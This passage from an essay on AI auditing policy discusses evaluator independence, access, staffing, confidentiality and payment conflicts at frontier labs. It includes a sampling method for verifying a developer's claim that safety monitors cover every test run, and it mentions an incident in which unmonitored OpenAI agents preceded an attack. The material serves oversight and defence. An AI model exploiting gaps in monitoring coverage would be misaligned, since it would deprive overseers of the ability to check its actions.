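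Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally, but they still allow other commercial ties. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, has such ties. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on one client, but it could still lose business. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. AB 1405 would rule out auditors with a "business" relationship that could impair their objectivity. Illinois excludes auditors with a "financial interest" in the developer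 but doesn't define the term, so it is less clear whether a joint business group would count.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for less. Mowshowitz hopes they are a step towards the original pledge.

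Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator with a staff pass learns much less if employees won't answer questions. Companies could reduce the problem by stating in writing what employees may tell evaluators and by letting evaluators interview them without a manager present.

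METR's team at Anthropic has six people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He is right that six people can't read everything. The cybersecurity evaluation transcripts that would take one person two years to read would take all six four months.

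They don't have to read everything, though, if they test particular claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify what the developer says about safety. Suppose a company claims that its monitors cover every test run, when in fact they miss 5%. If the evaluators pick 60 runs at random, the chance that they find at least one unmonitored run is

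1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

Six people could check for this kind of gap in a few days. A similar gap left OpenAI's agents unmonitored before the Hugging Face attack. The reviewers would have to draw their sample of runs from the computers' own records, because a list prepared by the company might leave out the same runs that its monitors missed.

Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The published commitments largely do not specify how much influence the findings must have. A modest improvement would be to require a named executive to answer each serious finding in writing before release, and to let the evaluators publish the answer.

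### Are there enough qualified people?

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, object that the state has ordered an audit from a profession that doesn't exist. Latham & Watkins also expects the pool of candidates to be small. Financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the institutional independence that the law requires.

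The shortage is real, but the Illinois law lets an auditing firm hire or contract specialists, so nobody has to be an expert in both fields. Developers and auditors also have until 2028 to prepare. As the calculation above shows, a less skilled reviewer with a different background can be worth more than another specialist from the same small group.

Relying on the same few reviewers is itself a problem. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its staff overlook a type of danger, they may overlook it at two of the leading developers. Adding SecureBio or Apollo helps only to the extent that their staff think differently from METR's and examine the evidence for themselves.

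Supporters of auditing often point to finance. At a hearing on AB 1405, reported by Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition said that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce replied that a register is premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that without them, a register would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust.

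Bennett has identified a weakness in the comparison with financial auditing. A financial auditor checks accounts against detailed rules that the company didn't write, whereas the Illinois auditor largely checks a developer against the developer's own framework. But common rules rarely exist before auditing begins. Early audits can show where auditors disagree, and SB 813 requires working groups of engineers and safety experts to help identify standards. Until those standards exist, a buyer should read an audit report for its evidence and treat the word "audited" with some caution.

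### Protecting secrets without blinding the auditor

An outsider with deep access could leak a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), a method for getting around its safeguards or a dangerous biological result. Each additional login also gives attackers another account to target. This objection to outside access is strongest for the most dangerous models, which also most need outside review.

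Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises, keep information confidential and accept limits on taking notes or copying material. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they can make the review worse. An auditor who isn't allowed to take notes will struggle to notice that a figure from March contradicts one from October. Letting auditors keep full notes on a secured computer that never leaves the building would be a better compromise.

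For some questions, the reviewer doesn't need access to the data. In Amsterdam, the journalists designed the tests and the city ran them. A developer could likewise run a reviewer's tests on secret material, provided that someone trustworthy confirms that it ran the right tests on the right model. In the most sensitive cases, government staff with security clearances could confirm this.

### When the client pays

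Illinois and California both forbid payments that depend on the result, but neither removes the auditor's interest in being hired again. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and a critical report lowers the auditor's chance of getting next year's contract from 90% to 50%. The expected loss is

0.40 × $2 million = $800,000,

even though the developer pays this year's fee in full. European Accreditation recognised the same conflict in the sales agent who earned €500 if his client kept its certificate. ISO/IEC 17065 separates evaluators from decision-makers within a certification body, but that body still needs clients.

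Nonprofits that use their own funding avoid part of this problem, and Anthropic is discussing pilots with some that would do so. They still depend on the developer for access, which may be worth more to a research organisation than a fee. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model", and nobody has settled on one yet.

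Publication limits leniency because other experts can criticise a weak report, and the threat of removal from California's register limits it too. But both work only if someone notices that a review was lenient, and redactions make that harder.

Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would be more effective. Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering its law, and it could fund the audits the same way. A public body could then assign each auditor for a fixed term of several years. Developers would still pay, but auditors would no longer risk losing next year's contract by writing a critical report.
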